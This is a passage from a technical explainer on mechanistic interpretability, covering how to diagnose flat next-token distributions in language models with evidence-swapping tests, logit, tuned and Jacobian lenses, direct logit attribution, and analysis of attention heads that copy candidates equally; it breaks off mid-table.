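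In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that would make a model output a given distribution. Distributions with very high or very low entropy were generally easier to approximate than those in between, and distributions produced by other language models were easier than random ones. A failed search doesn't prove that the model can't produce a distribution, since the search may have missed a prompt. For a specific set of candidate tokens, an analyst can check whether the unembedding allows an even split by looking for a vector h that gives the candidates equal logits and all other tokens lower ones. If such a vector exists, the unembedding doesn't prevent the split.

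### Varying the evidence

The most useful test before examining the model's internals is to change the evidence in the prompt and see whether the output changes accordingly. Suppose a prompt describes a bag with five red and five blue balls, and the model gives "red" and "blue" nearly equal probability for the next draw. The model may have calculated this correctly from the counts, or it may be ignoring them. Changing the counts to nine red and one blue, and then to one red and nine blue, distinguishes these cases, because the probabilities should shift with the counts only if the model is using them. The log-odds in the table are invented.

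| Balls in the bag | Correct log-odds, red against blue | Output follows the evidence | Output ignores it | Output overreacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 5 blue | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 red, 1 blue | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| 1 red, 9 blue | −2.2 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −8.0 |

The first row is the same for all three models. A straight line summarises the rest:

model log-odds = a + b × correct log-odds

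The intercept a is the model's bias when the evidence is balanced, and the slope b is its response to evidence. A flat output is justified when a is close to 0 and b is close to 1. In the table, b is about 0.9 in the first case, 0.05 in the second and 3.6 in the third. The second model barely responds to evidence, so its output for five and five is right only by accident. The base models in the coin-flip study had a slope near zero when told the coin's bias and a clearly positive slope when shown actual flips. GPT-4o overreacted extremely, with a value of 14.75 where 0.85 was correct.

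The edited prompts should differ as little as possible except in the evidence. Swapping the numbers for red and blue keeps the length and wording the same, and also swapping the order in which the prompt mentions the colors shows whether the model favors the one mentioned first. Intermediate cases such as six and four are useful because a model can give the right answer at the extremes without getting the proportions right. If the evidence is a fact the model may never have learned, as with a multiple-choice question answered at chance level, one can add the fact to the prompt.

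Comparing only the candidates can miss the geometric problem. In the sentence about the king and the woman, evidence for either one moves the output correctly, and their log-odds are zero when the evidence is balanced, so a would be 0 and b could be 1. The problem can be detected from the candidate mass and the list of most probable tokens, because "queen" and "man" gain probability when the evidence is balanced.

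## Following the distribution through the layers with the logit lens

If changing the evidence in the prompt shows that a flat output is wrong, the next step is to find where in the model the candidates became equal or failed to separate. The usual starting point is the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer directly into probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. It requires no training and takes only one run of the model.

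### The procedure

Let x_ℓ be the residual stream after layer ℓ at the position where the model predicts the next token, and let L be the last layer. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so

x_L = x_ℓ + (the outputs of layers ℓ + 1 to L)

The model computes its real output from x_L. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as setting the later layers' outputs to zero. What remains goes through the final normalisation and the unembedding as usual:

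p_ℓ = softmax(N(x_ℓ) W_U)

At the last layer (ℓ = L), the logit lens computes the model's actual output, so its probabilities should match the model's. If they don't, the code has a mistake, such as a missing normalisation.

Some descriptions of the logit lens omit the normalisation, N. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines the lens as the unembedding applied directly to the stream. That conveys the idea, but measuring flatness requires N, because its divisor scales the logit differences and varies from layer to layer.

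At every layer, the analyst records the candidate mass, the candidate shares and the normalised entropy, as for the final output. The signed log-odds are also worth recording, since normalised entropy doesn't change if the lead passes from one candidate to the other. Recording σ(x_ℓ), the divisor in the normalisation, shows whether the differences shrank because the stream grew. The analyst can also take a reading between the attention block and the MLP of each layer, which doubles the number of points.

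### What the lens showed on GPT-2

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers long, as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The plots used the normalised stream before the learned γ and β, a small departure from the formula above. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later readings were words of the right part of speech or register, and then increasingly good guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess would have made the word "autoreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "autoregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", but the model ended on a comma, and the correct word was "billion".

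In most cases, the model's final top-ranked token already ranked high by the middle layers, though the order of the leading tokens could still change. In GPT-2, then, the set of plausible tokens often emerges before their order. When the output is flat and the candidate mass is high, the second half of the layers is therefore a sensible place to look for why the candidates were not separated.

In the post, nostalgebraist also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each reading and the final output. It fell abruptly after the first layer and then smoothly, and nostalgebraist at first concluded that the model discards the input token immediately. Two readers suggested comparing the readings with the input as well, and this comparison showed a much smaller jump. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which is too low to appear in a list of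 top guesses but far above average. Information can therefore persist in the residual stream without appearing among the most probable tokens.

One test text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers, even though it could be copied from the first occurrence. A low rank at layer 40 of 48 therefore doesn't show that the model has failed to find a candidate.

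### Four trajectories to the same output

The table below gives invented readings for two candidates, X and Y, in a 24-layer model. Each cell shows the candidate mass, then the log-odds of X against Y. Every row ends with the same output, a probability of 0.499 for X and 0.451 for Y, with a normalised entropy of 0.998.

| Trajectory (invented numbers) | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
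| Candidates never separate | 0.02, 0.0 | 0.40, 0.1 | 0.85, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.1 |
| Candidates rise together late | 0.00, 0.1 | 0.00, 0.0 | 0.01, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.1 |
| Candidates separate, then flatten | 0.02, 0.2 | 0.50, 1.8 | 0.90, 3.0 | 0.95, 0.1 |
| Opposing contributions cancel | 0.02, 0.0 | 0.45, 0.2 | 0.85, −0.1 | 0.95, 0.1 |

When the two candidates never separate, their combined probability rises over many layers while the log-odds between them stay near zero. The model has narrowed the answer down to X or Y without favouring either. The evidence needed to choose between them may be missing from the prompt or from what the model learned. Or it may be in the prompt but not reach the last position, for example because the attention heads copy both candidates equally or spread their weight over too many tokens.

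When the two candidates rise together late, their combined probability stays close to zero for three quarters of the layers and then jumps. This suggests that a few late components raise both logits, perhaps because they promote any word of the right type. The search for these components can then be limited to the six layers after layer 18. If nothing else raises the two words, the earlier layers may have done little to identify them as the right candidates.

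In the row where the candidates separate and then flatten, X has 95% of the candidate mass at layer 18, and the normalised entropy is 0.28. The model had enough information to favour X, but something later removed the effect. The log-odds fall almost to zero while the total candidate mass rises slightly. Scaling down every logit would normally have lowered that mass sharply, so a general loss of confidence is a poor explanation. A late component that lowers X's logit or raises Y's fits much better.

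In the logit lens, opposing contributions that cancel look almost the same as candidates that never separate. If two attention heads raise a candidate's logit and the MLP in the same layer lowers it by the same amount, readings taken after each layer show neither change. The two cases need different explanations, and telling them apart requires measuring the contributions of individual components.

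Real trajectories are messier than these. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) describes a workshop at which a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of word pairs, from "man: woman" to "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) measured how long the top-ranked token can keep changing. On questions about a set of documents, the gap between the layer where the correct token first took the lead and the layer from which it stayed in the lead was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. A lead for X at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the candidates separated, and a lead that lasts for several layers and recurs on similar prompts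 is much better evidence.

### Splitting a logit difference among heads and MLPs

Direct logit attribution divides the final logit difference into one amount for each component. It relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Let c stand for any vector added to the stream at the last position: the initial token vector, including any position information, the output of a head, or the output of an MLP, together with any learned constants. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so it can be done for each vector separately, and

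l_X − l_Y = Σ_c ((c − mean(c)) ⊙ γ) · (u_X − u_Y) / σ(x_L) + β · (u_X − u_Y)

Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution to the log-odds, given the actual value of σ(x_L). The last term comes from the learned bias and is the same for every prompt.

In an invented example of the cancelling case, two heads in layer 15 add 2.6 and 1.5, the MLP in layer 15 adds −4.1, and everything else adds a net 0.1, for a total of 0.1. If the candidates never separated, the total would also be 0.1, but no component would contribute more than about 0.2 in either direction.

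A lens reading divides by σ(x_ℓ), whereas attribution divides every contribution by σ(x_L). The difference matters when the candidates' probabilities separate and then become nearly equal. Suppose that by layer 18 the components have added 6 along the relevant direction and σ is 2, so the reading is 3.0. If the stream then grows until σ is 4, the same contributions come to 1.5, and later components need to add only −1.4 to bring the log-odds down to 0.1. About half of the fall came from growth of the stream and half from components that favoured Y. Anyone who looked only at the lens readings might search for a component that contributed −2.9 and find none.

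A logit difference also doesn't change when a component raises both candidates' logits equally. To explain a late joint rise, one can instead attribute the candidates' average logit minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary. The calculation is the same with (u_X + u_Y)/2 − ū in place of u_X − u_Y, where ū is the average of all the unembedding columns. Subtracting the vocabulary average excludes contributions that raise every logit by the same amount, since these change no probability. With invented numbers again, a late MLP might add 9 to this quantity and only 0.1 to the difference between X and Y.

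The method measures only what a component adds directly to the output, so a head whose output determines which name a later head copies may show no contribution. It also misses effects that pass through σ(x_L), which it holds fixed. Some cancellation is normal, because the contributions of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs will almost always include both positive and negative values. Before calling cancellation the cause of a flat output, an analyst should compare the contributions with those on similar prompts where the model is confident. If the MLP in layer 15 also subtracts 4.1 from X on those prompts, the more interesting question is why the heads added less than usual when the output was flat.

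### When a flat reading is an artefact of the lens

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent a preference for a token in the same direction that the unembedding uses. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the residual stream at each layer, which would make the readings meaningless without losing any information. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 mostly avoids this. First, each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the directions alone is the easiest thing to learn. Second, training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

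A two-dimensional example shows how a different basis produces a flat reading. Let u_X − u_Y be (1, 0), and suppose that an early layer stores a strong preference for X as (0, 3). The dot product is zero, so the lens gives X and Y equal probabilities (ignoring normalisation). If a later layer adds (3, −3), the stream becomes (3, 0) and the log-odds jump to 3. The later layer only translated a preference that was already there, though the jump makes it look as if the decision happened at that layer. If no later layer did the translation, the final output would be flat even though the stream contained the answer. Kongmanee notes more generally that the correct answer may still be decodable from a layer where the logit lens performs poorly.

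How often this happens depends on the model. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable logit-lens predictions before layer 21 in their example, even when they kept the model's last layer in the calculation. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token. In such a layer, the candidates may have similar tiny probabilities because the lens is reading out the input token.

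The lens can also systematically favour certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large amount of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final outputs. If the lens were unbiased, each token would have the same average probability in both. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the average final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, was 0.0068 bits.

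Such a bias can hide a preference. Suppose that at layer 12 the log-odds of X against Y are 0.1 on a prompt with evidence for X and −2.9 on a matched prompt with evidence for Y. The first value alone suggests almost no preference. But half the sum, −1.4, is an offset that doesn't depend on the evidence, and half the difference, 1.5, is the response to the evidence. The model has already separated the candidates at this layer, but on the first prompt the offset nearly cancels the response. Comparing pairs of prompts with the evidence swapped is therefore useful at every layer, not just at the output.

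A few very large entries in the residual stream can also flatten the readings, because they raise σ(x_ℓ) and so shrink every logit difference. If 766 entries have a typical size of 1 and two have a size of 100, σ is about 5.2 instead of 1, and log-odds of 3 become 0.6. A later layer can restore the original difference by removing the large entries, without adding any information about X or Y. Belrose and colleagues report that in Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two such outlier dimensions, which then dominate the variation in the stream. A sudden rise in σ at the layer where the readings become flat suggests that large entries are the cause.

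### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, tries to correct these errors by learning how each layer's stream corresponds to the last layer's. It multiplies the stream by a matrix A_ℓ and adds a vector b_ℓ before applying the ordinary logit lens:

p_ℓ = softmax(N(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ) W_U)

The vector b_ℓ makes up for the average output of the layers that the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A_ℓ handles the change of basis, and in the two-dimensional example it could turn (0, 3) into (3, 0). The language model itself stays frozen. Training chooses A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens reading:

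minimise E[D(p_L ‖ p_ℓ)]

Belrose and colleagues started each matrix as the identity, so that the tuned lens began as a logit lens, and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They tested models with up to 20 billion parameters. At every depth, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did and was much less biased towards particular tokens. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna, and the two did not differ significantly on a set of chat conversations. Researchers can therefore use one lens on both a base model and its fine-tuned version to check whether instruction tuning changed a flat output.

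The training objective affects what a flat reading means. A linear map plus a constant cannot distinguish every context from every other. For contexts it cannot tell apart, the reading with the lowest average divergence is the average of their final outputs. For example, a model might be going to answer four exam questions confidently, each with a different letter. If the lens cannot yet tell the questions apart, its best reading for each one is about 25% per letter. An even split therefore means that this kind of map cannot yet recover the answer, and the model may still be about to give a confident output.

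The main objection is that a trained map may add information instead of translating what is there. Belrose and colleagues anticipated this and trained the lens on the model's own outputs rather than on the correct next tokens, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model doesn't use. They also found in experiments that the features that most influenced the lens tended to influence the model's output as well. Training on the model's outputs addresses the concern about outside facts, but the lens can still use correlations between an early layer and the final output that the later layers don't use.

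In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report evidence of this from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards and skipped "Mars". In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b_ℓ. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. The constant is the same for every prompt, so any improvement from it reflects typical outputs rather than the particular prompt.

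If the tuned lens gives X and Y equal shares at an early layer, the equality may come from the lens's constant term. If it does, the shares will hardly change across a few unrelated prompts. The logit lens, by contrast, can miss a preference that a simple change of basis would reveal. If both lenses give equal shares at a late layer, and swapping the evidence changes neither result, the model has probably not separated the candidates at that layer. If only the tuned lens separates them, the information is in the residual stream, but the model may not be using it.

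### Entropy across the layers

Another approach measures only how concentrated the distribution is at each layer, regardless of which tokens are likely. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Irwin and colleagues (2025) compute the entropy of the logit-lens distribution after every layer and call the resulting list an entropy profile. They gave nine models from three families the same prompt for a short essay and averaged each model's profiles over 64 generated tokens. In the GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In the Gemma models, it started low, rose in the middle layers and fell again just before the end. The Llama profiles had a similar shape to Gemma's, but with a steeper rise and a longer high stretch. Within each family, models of different sizes had similar profiles when layer position was expressed as a percentage of total depth.

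The profiles also depend on the task. Ali and colleagues gave six instruction-tuned models 2,400 prompts that asked them to continue a story, count its words or identify its subject or moral. A simple classifier given only the profiles could tell the three tasks apart, scoring between 0.95 and 0.98 where guessing would score 0.5. They also report that the profiles correlate with whether a model answers multiple-choice questions correctly.

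These results show that high entropy in the middle layers of a Llama model is ordinary and needs no special explanation. Ali and colleagues conjecture that such phases let a model consider more options before settling on one, but errors in the logit lens could produce some of the same patterns. Because the entropy here is measured over the entire vocabulary, it can fall from 8 nats to 1.4 as a model narrows its output to four letters, while the normalised entropy of those letters stays at 1, meaning they remain equally probable. A sharp fall in the entropy profile therefore doesn't show that the model has begun to favour one of the candidates.

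### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different way to allow for changes between layers. Instead of training a map to predict the output, they measured how small changes at one layer affect the last one. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its derivatives, and theirs contains the derivative of every entry of the final residual stream with respect to every entry of the stream at layer ℓ:

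J_ℓ = E[∂x_L(t′) / ∂x_ℓ(t)], with t′ ≥ t

The average runs over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, over the positions t in each text, and over the same and all later positions t′. The lens then uses J_ℓ as a replacement for the remaining layers:

p_ℓ = softmax(N(J_ℓ x_ℓ) W_U)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this lens is the same as the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a high score for a token means that the stream at this point tends to make the model produce that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens could find known intermediate steps that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. It did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six types of prompt, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On multi-step questions, removing its directions from the stream changed the output about twice as much as removing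 those of the other lenses.

The Jacobian lens matched the model's own next-token distribution worst of the three, and through most of the network it was further off than the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they want to see intermediate steps rather than early versions of the output. But the mismatch makes the lens a poor choice for measuring candidate shares. Its best use on a flat output is to look for the fact that should have decided between the candidates. If a model gives "red" and "blue" equal probabilities for the colour of the fourth planet, and the lens shows "Mars" in the middle layers, the problem probably lies in the step from the planet to its colour.

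An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. It used 30 texts to compute the Jacobian, later 150, and checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This mostly agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who found the same weakness on the same kind of measure. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after the current one, which is harder to reconcile with its purpose. Still, the attempt didn't test for intermediate steps, both models are much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

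The attempt also revealed a problem that applies to any lens. The learned bias β in GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed amount to each token's logit in every reading. This amount varies between tokens and correlates with their frequency (about 0.66 on a logarithmic scale). When the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries to zero, the lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top guesses were commas, spaces and other common tokens, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts.

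## Attention that copies several candidates equally

If two candidates gain probability through the layers but stay equally likely, an attention head may be copying both. A head that attends equally to two candidate names, and raises the logit of whatever it attends to, adds the same amount to both logits. This raises both names relative to the rest of the vocabulary without changing the difference between them.

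### From attention weights to probabilities

Let a_X and a_Y be the weights that a head at the last position gives to X and Y in the prompt. Suppose that putting all its weight on one candidate would raise that candidate's logit by s and leave the other's unchanged. The number s is the head's copying strength, and it already includes the division by σ(x_L). If no other component separates the candidates, their log-odds are

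l_X − l_Y = s · a_X − s · a_Y = s (a_X − a_Y)

| Attention to X and Y | Log-odds, s = 10 | Probabilities, s = 10 | Log-odds, s = 1 | Probabilities, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 50%, 50% | 0 | 50%, 50% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 2.0 | 88%, 12% | 0.2 | 55%, 45% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 8.0 | 99.97%, 0.03% | 0.8 | 69%, 31% |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 10.0 | 99.995%, 0.005% | 1.0 | 73%, 27% |

With a copying strength of 10 and equal weights, each candidate's logit rises by 5. This multiplies its odds against any unaffected token by 148, so the candidate mass can become very high while the normalised entropy stays at 1. With a strength of 1, weak copying keeps the output fairly flat even when the head attends only to X.

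A strong copying head also magnifies small differences in attention. The ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their attention scores, so a score difference of 0.41 produces weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At a strength of 10, the 0.2 difference in weight becomes log-odds of 2. To keep the output within 55–45, the weights can be no further apart than 0.51 and 0.49. If a strong head's weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the output is still flat, some other component must be offsetting the difference.

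The candidates don't always receive all of a head's attention. If their weights are 0.18 and 0.12, with the rest on other tokens, the ratio is still 3 to 2, as it is for 0.6 and 0.4, but the log-odds are only 0.6 at a strength of 10. Long prompts can shrink the weights this way, which is a separate cause of flat outputs.

### One head and two names

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models small enough to show equal copying in isolation. Indirect object identification means choosing which of two names completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Adhikari replaced the sentences with sequences made up of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and an end marker, after which the model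 must give the unrepeated name. With six names there are 60 possible sequences. The models had no MLPs or normalisation, and their residual stream was eight numbers wide.

A model with no layers gave each of the six names a probability of about 16.7%, because it could use only the end marker, which is the same in every sequence. A model with one layer and one head gave about 50% to each of the two names in the prompt. It had learned to rule out the other four names but not to identify which of the two was correct.

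Two matrices describe what this head does. The query-key circuit W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ, where W_E is the matrix of token vectors, contains the attention score for every pair of tokens. The value-output circuit W_E W_V W_O W_U contains how much attending to each token changes each logit. In the one-head model's query-key circuit, the end marker's attention scores were almost the same for every token. In its value-output circuit, each name had a large positive effect on its own logit and small negative effects on the other names' logits. The end marker attended about equally to the first two names, so the head raised both logits by similar amounts.

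Simple algebra explains why one head can't do better if it treats all six names alike. The query always comes from the same end marker, so the weights a_1, a_2 and a_3 on the three names depend only on their positions. The log-odds of the right name against the repeated one are

s (a_1 − a_2 − a_3), if the right name comes first

s (a_2 − a_1 − a_3), if the right name comes second

These add up to −2s · a_3. If s is positive, the sum can't be positive, so the head can't favour the right name in both orders. The lowest average loss comes from ignoring the third name and splitting the weight equally between the first two, which gives 50–50 every time. If s is negative, the head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. It can then put the right name above the repeated one, but never above the four names absent from the prompt.

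### Breaking the tie with a second head or layer

Splitting the same number of parameters between two heads in one layer gave 100% accuracy. An invented example shows why two heads are enough. The first head adds 5 to the logits of both names. The second puts all its attention weight on the third name, which is always the repeated one, and lowers that name's logit by 10. The right name ends with a logit of 5, the repeated name with −5 and the absent names with 0, so the right name has a probability of 97%.

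The trained model's solution was similar but less tidy. Its first head attended to the first two names and mostly raised the scores of both. Its second head attended to the third name and to whichever of the first two was unrepeated, and it mostly raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's. The two heads' effects on the wrong name therefore roughly cancelled. The second head's output also had a smaller component that raised both names, so the two heads' roles weren't fully separate.

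Position was important to this solution. When Adhikari gave all the names the same averaged vector, the first head's attention pattern hardly changed, so it was selecting positions rather than particular names. The same architecture trained without position information reached only about 70% accuracy and gave the right name an average probability of about 67%.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. In the first layer, the third name attended more to the unrepeated name than to its own earlier copy. In the second, the end marker attended mainly to the third name's position, where information about the unrepeated name was now available. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from one of the second layer's inputs at a time, accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. The abstract attributes the result mainly to queries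 and keys, but these figures suggest that queries and values mattered most.

Because every training batch contained all 60 sequences, the perfect accuracy doesn't measure how well the model would do on new ones. The sequences also had a fixed length and order, so a model of natural sentences may need a more complicated solution.

### The same problem in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small's solution is more complicated. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of its performance on natural sentences of this kind to 26 heads. Three of them, the name mover heads, copy names to the output. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding. For the name mover heads, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

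These heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. They attend to it more than to the repeated name largely because earlier heads detect the repeated name and change the name movers' queries to reduce attention to it. Wang and colleagues call these earlier heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, which is the repeated name. The query at the last position therefore depends on the prompt, unlike in Adhikari's one-layer model. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

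In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested GPT-2 Medium on prompts that give a worked example, then describe three other coloured objects and ask for the colour of one. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. A few attention heads carry information about the question to the last position, and other heads then copy a colour. Many of these copying heads also copy names in a different task.

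When Merullo and colleagues blocked those heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads left accuracy at about 50%. The model's inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours instead of targeting the wrong ones. Making four heads behave more as they do in the name task raised accuracy to 93.7%. The copying heads could evidently produce the right colour once they received a useful signal about which one to copy. But accuracy is an average over prompts, so a score near one third doesn't prove that each output was flat.

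### Copying from several earlier matches

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues identified, can also copy several candidates. They attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and copy them. They rely on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, the preceding token. If the current token is "Ann" and it appeared six times before, followed three times by "said" and three times by "went", an induction head that weights all six matches equally adds the same amount to both words' scores.

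Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small attention-only transformers on sequences of two or three possible tokens. The probabilities for the next token depended only on the current one, and each sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. If the current token i has appeared N_i times before and j followed it c_ij times, the best estimate for k possible tokens has the same form as the coin-flip formula, with one imaginary occurrence of each token:

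P(j after i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

With no earlier occurrences, this estimate is 1/k for every token, so a uniform output is correct. As the counts grow, the estimate approaches the observed frequencies. Edelman and colleagues proved that two layers with one head each can compute these frequencies. The first layer copies the previous token into each position, and the second gives equal weight to every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token. The attention patterns of trained models matched this construction, and their loss came close to the best possible.

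The copying strength affects whether the output probabilities match the observed frequencies. Suppose B followed the current token 60% of the time and C 40%. A head that weights the matches equally gives them 0.6 and 0.4 of its attention, but with a strength of 10 the output probabilities are 88% and 12%. A strength of about 2 gives the correct 60% and 40%. No single strength is right for every frequency, though, because softmax gives the right probabilities when its inputs are their logarithms, and the head's output is proportional to the probabilities themselves. At a strength of 2, observed frequencies of 90% and 10% give output probabilities of 83% and 17%. Edelman and colleagues note this mismatch and report that a linear approximation to the logarithm still gets close to the best possible loss in practice.

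During training, the models' predictions were first uniform, then followed the frequency of each token in the current sequence, and finally followed the frequency of each token after the current one. The second stage is a unigram prediction based on the prompt instead of the training text. As with the alternating coin flips, these counts ignore order, so the output can be nearly flat and wrong. After A B A B A B A B A B A, A has appeared six times and B five, so a unigram prediction gives A about 55%. But B has followed A all five times, so the formula gives B a probability of 6/7, or 86%.

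Models with one layer never made the final transition. In a harder version where the next token depended on the previous two, models with one head per layer did no better than predictions from the current token alone, while models with three heads per layer came close to the best possible loss. A model with too few heads can therefore average over matches that it should distinguish. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited training data and didn't explore how robust the model is to changes in the distribution of sequences.

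Larger models may not weight all matches equally. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can give each match a weight that grows exponentially with the amount of preceding text it shares with the current context. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a pretrained model. Its 13 main retrieval heads gave more weight to two-token matches than to one-token matches, in some cases about ten times more. This evidence comes only from attention patterns, since the study didn't ablate any heads. With such weighting, two candidates can tie even if they have different numbers of matches. If a two-token match gets seven times the weight of a one-token match, one two-token match followed by X balances seven one-token matches followed by Y.

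### Finding one item among many

Sometimes the prompt contains many similar items and the question concerns only one. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the model has to retrieve the name that belongs with "pie". Researchers call the connection between the name and the food binding. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models tag the members of each group with a shared identifier and use it to find them later.

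Earlier studies with two or three groups suggested that models retrieve an answer by its group's position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this with up to 20 groups and found three signals. The positional signal points to a place in the list, such as the second group. The lexical signal points to the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive signal points directly to the answer token. It is useful when the answer ("Ann") comes before the word in the question ("pie"), because attention can't carry information backwards from "pie" to "Ann".

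To separate the signals, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two prompts with the same kind of list but different pairings, chosen so that each signal would lead to a different item. They copied the residual stream at the last position from one run into the other, at a layer where it contained the signals but not yet the answer. With 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the output almost entirely near the start and end of the list, but only about 20% of the time in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one it indicated. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the positional signal in the middle weakened as the number of groups grew.

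They fitted a simple formula to the logit of the item in group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, τ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three signals indicate, and each square bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve of width τ centered on i_P. On one task with Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's output distributions, where 1 means identical. A version with only an exact positional signal scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 of a uniform distribution.

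Under the formula, a wide positional signal flattens the output. In an invented example, a curve of width 0.5 adds 8.0 to the correct item's logit and 1.1 to each neighbour's, which makes the correct item about a thousand times as likely as a neighbour. If the curve widens to 3, it adds 1.33 to the correct item's logit and 1.26 to each neighbour's, so the correct item is only 7% more likely than a neighbour. A lexical or reflexive signal that adds 5 to the correct item's logit would make it clearly the most likely again.

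When all the signals agree, as they do on an ordinary prompt, models usually answer correctly, so a long list doesn't by itself produce a tie. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged distributions over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, so a wide average doesn't show that the individual outputs were flat. They did find a plausible cause of failure in longer texts. Inserting filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical signal, and with 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

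If an item's attributes change during the text, both the old and new values can become candidates. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) identified a small group of heads in Gemma and Llama models that uses the updated value when the prompt asks about the item. Binding information appeared in both queries and keys in Gemma but mainly in keys in Llama, so an analyst who looks only at the queries could miss it in a Llama model.

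### Recognising even copying

Equal copying can be recognised by one or more heads at the last position that put most of their attention on the candidates, divide it about evenly, and make large positive contributions to both logits. The candidates' total probability rises at those heads' layers, while the log-odds between them stay near zero. On similar prompts that the model answers confidently, the same heads should favour one candidate.

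An attention map shows only the weights. The four invented heads in the table have identical maps, with weights of 0.5 on X and 0.5 on Y.

| Head | Strength for X, Y | Added to logits of X, Y | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
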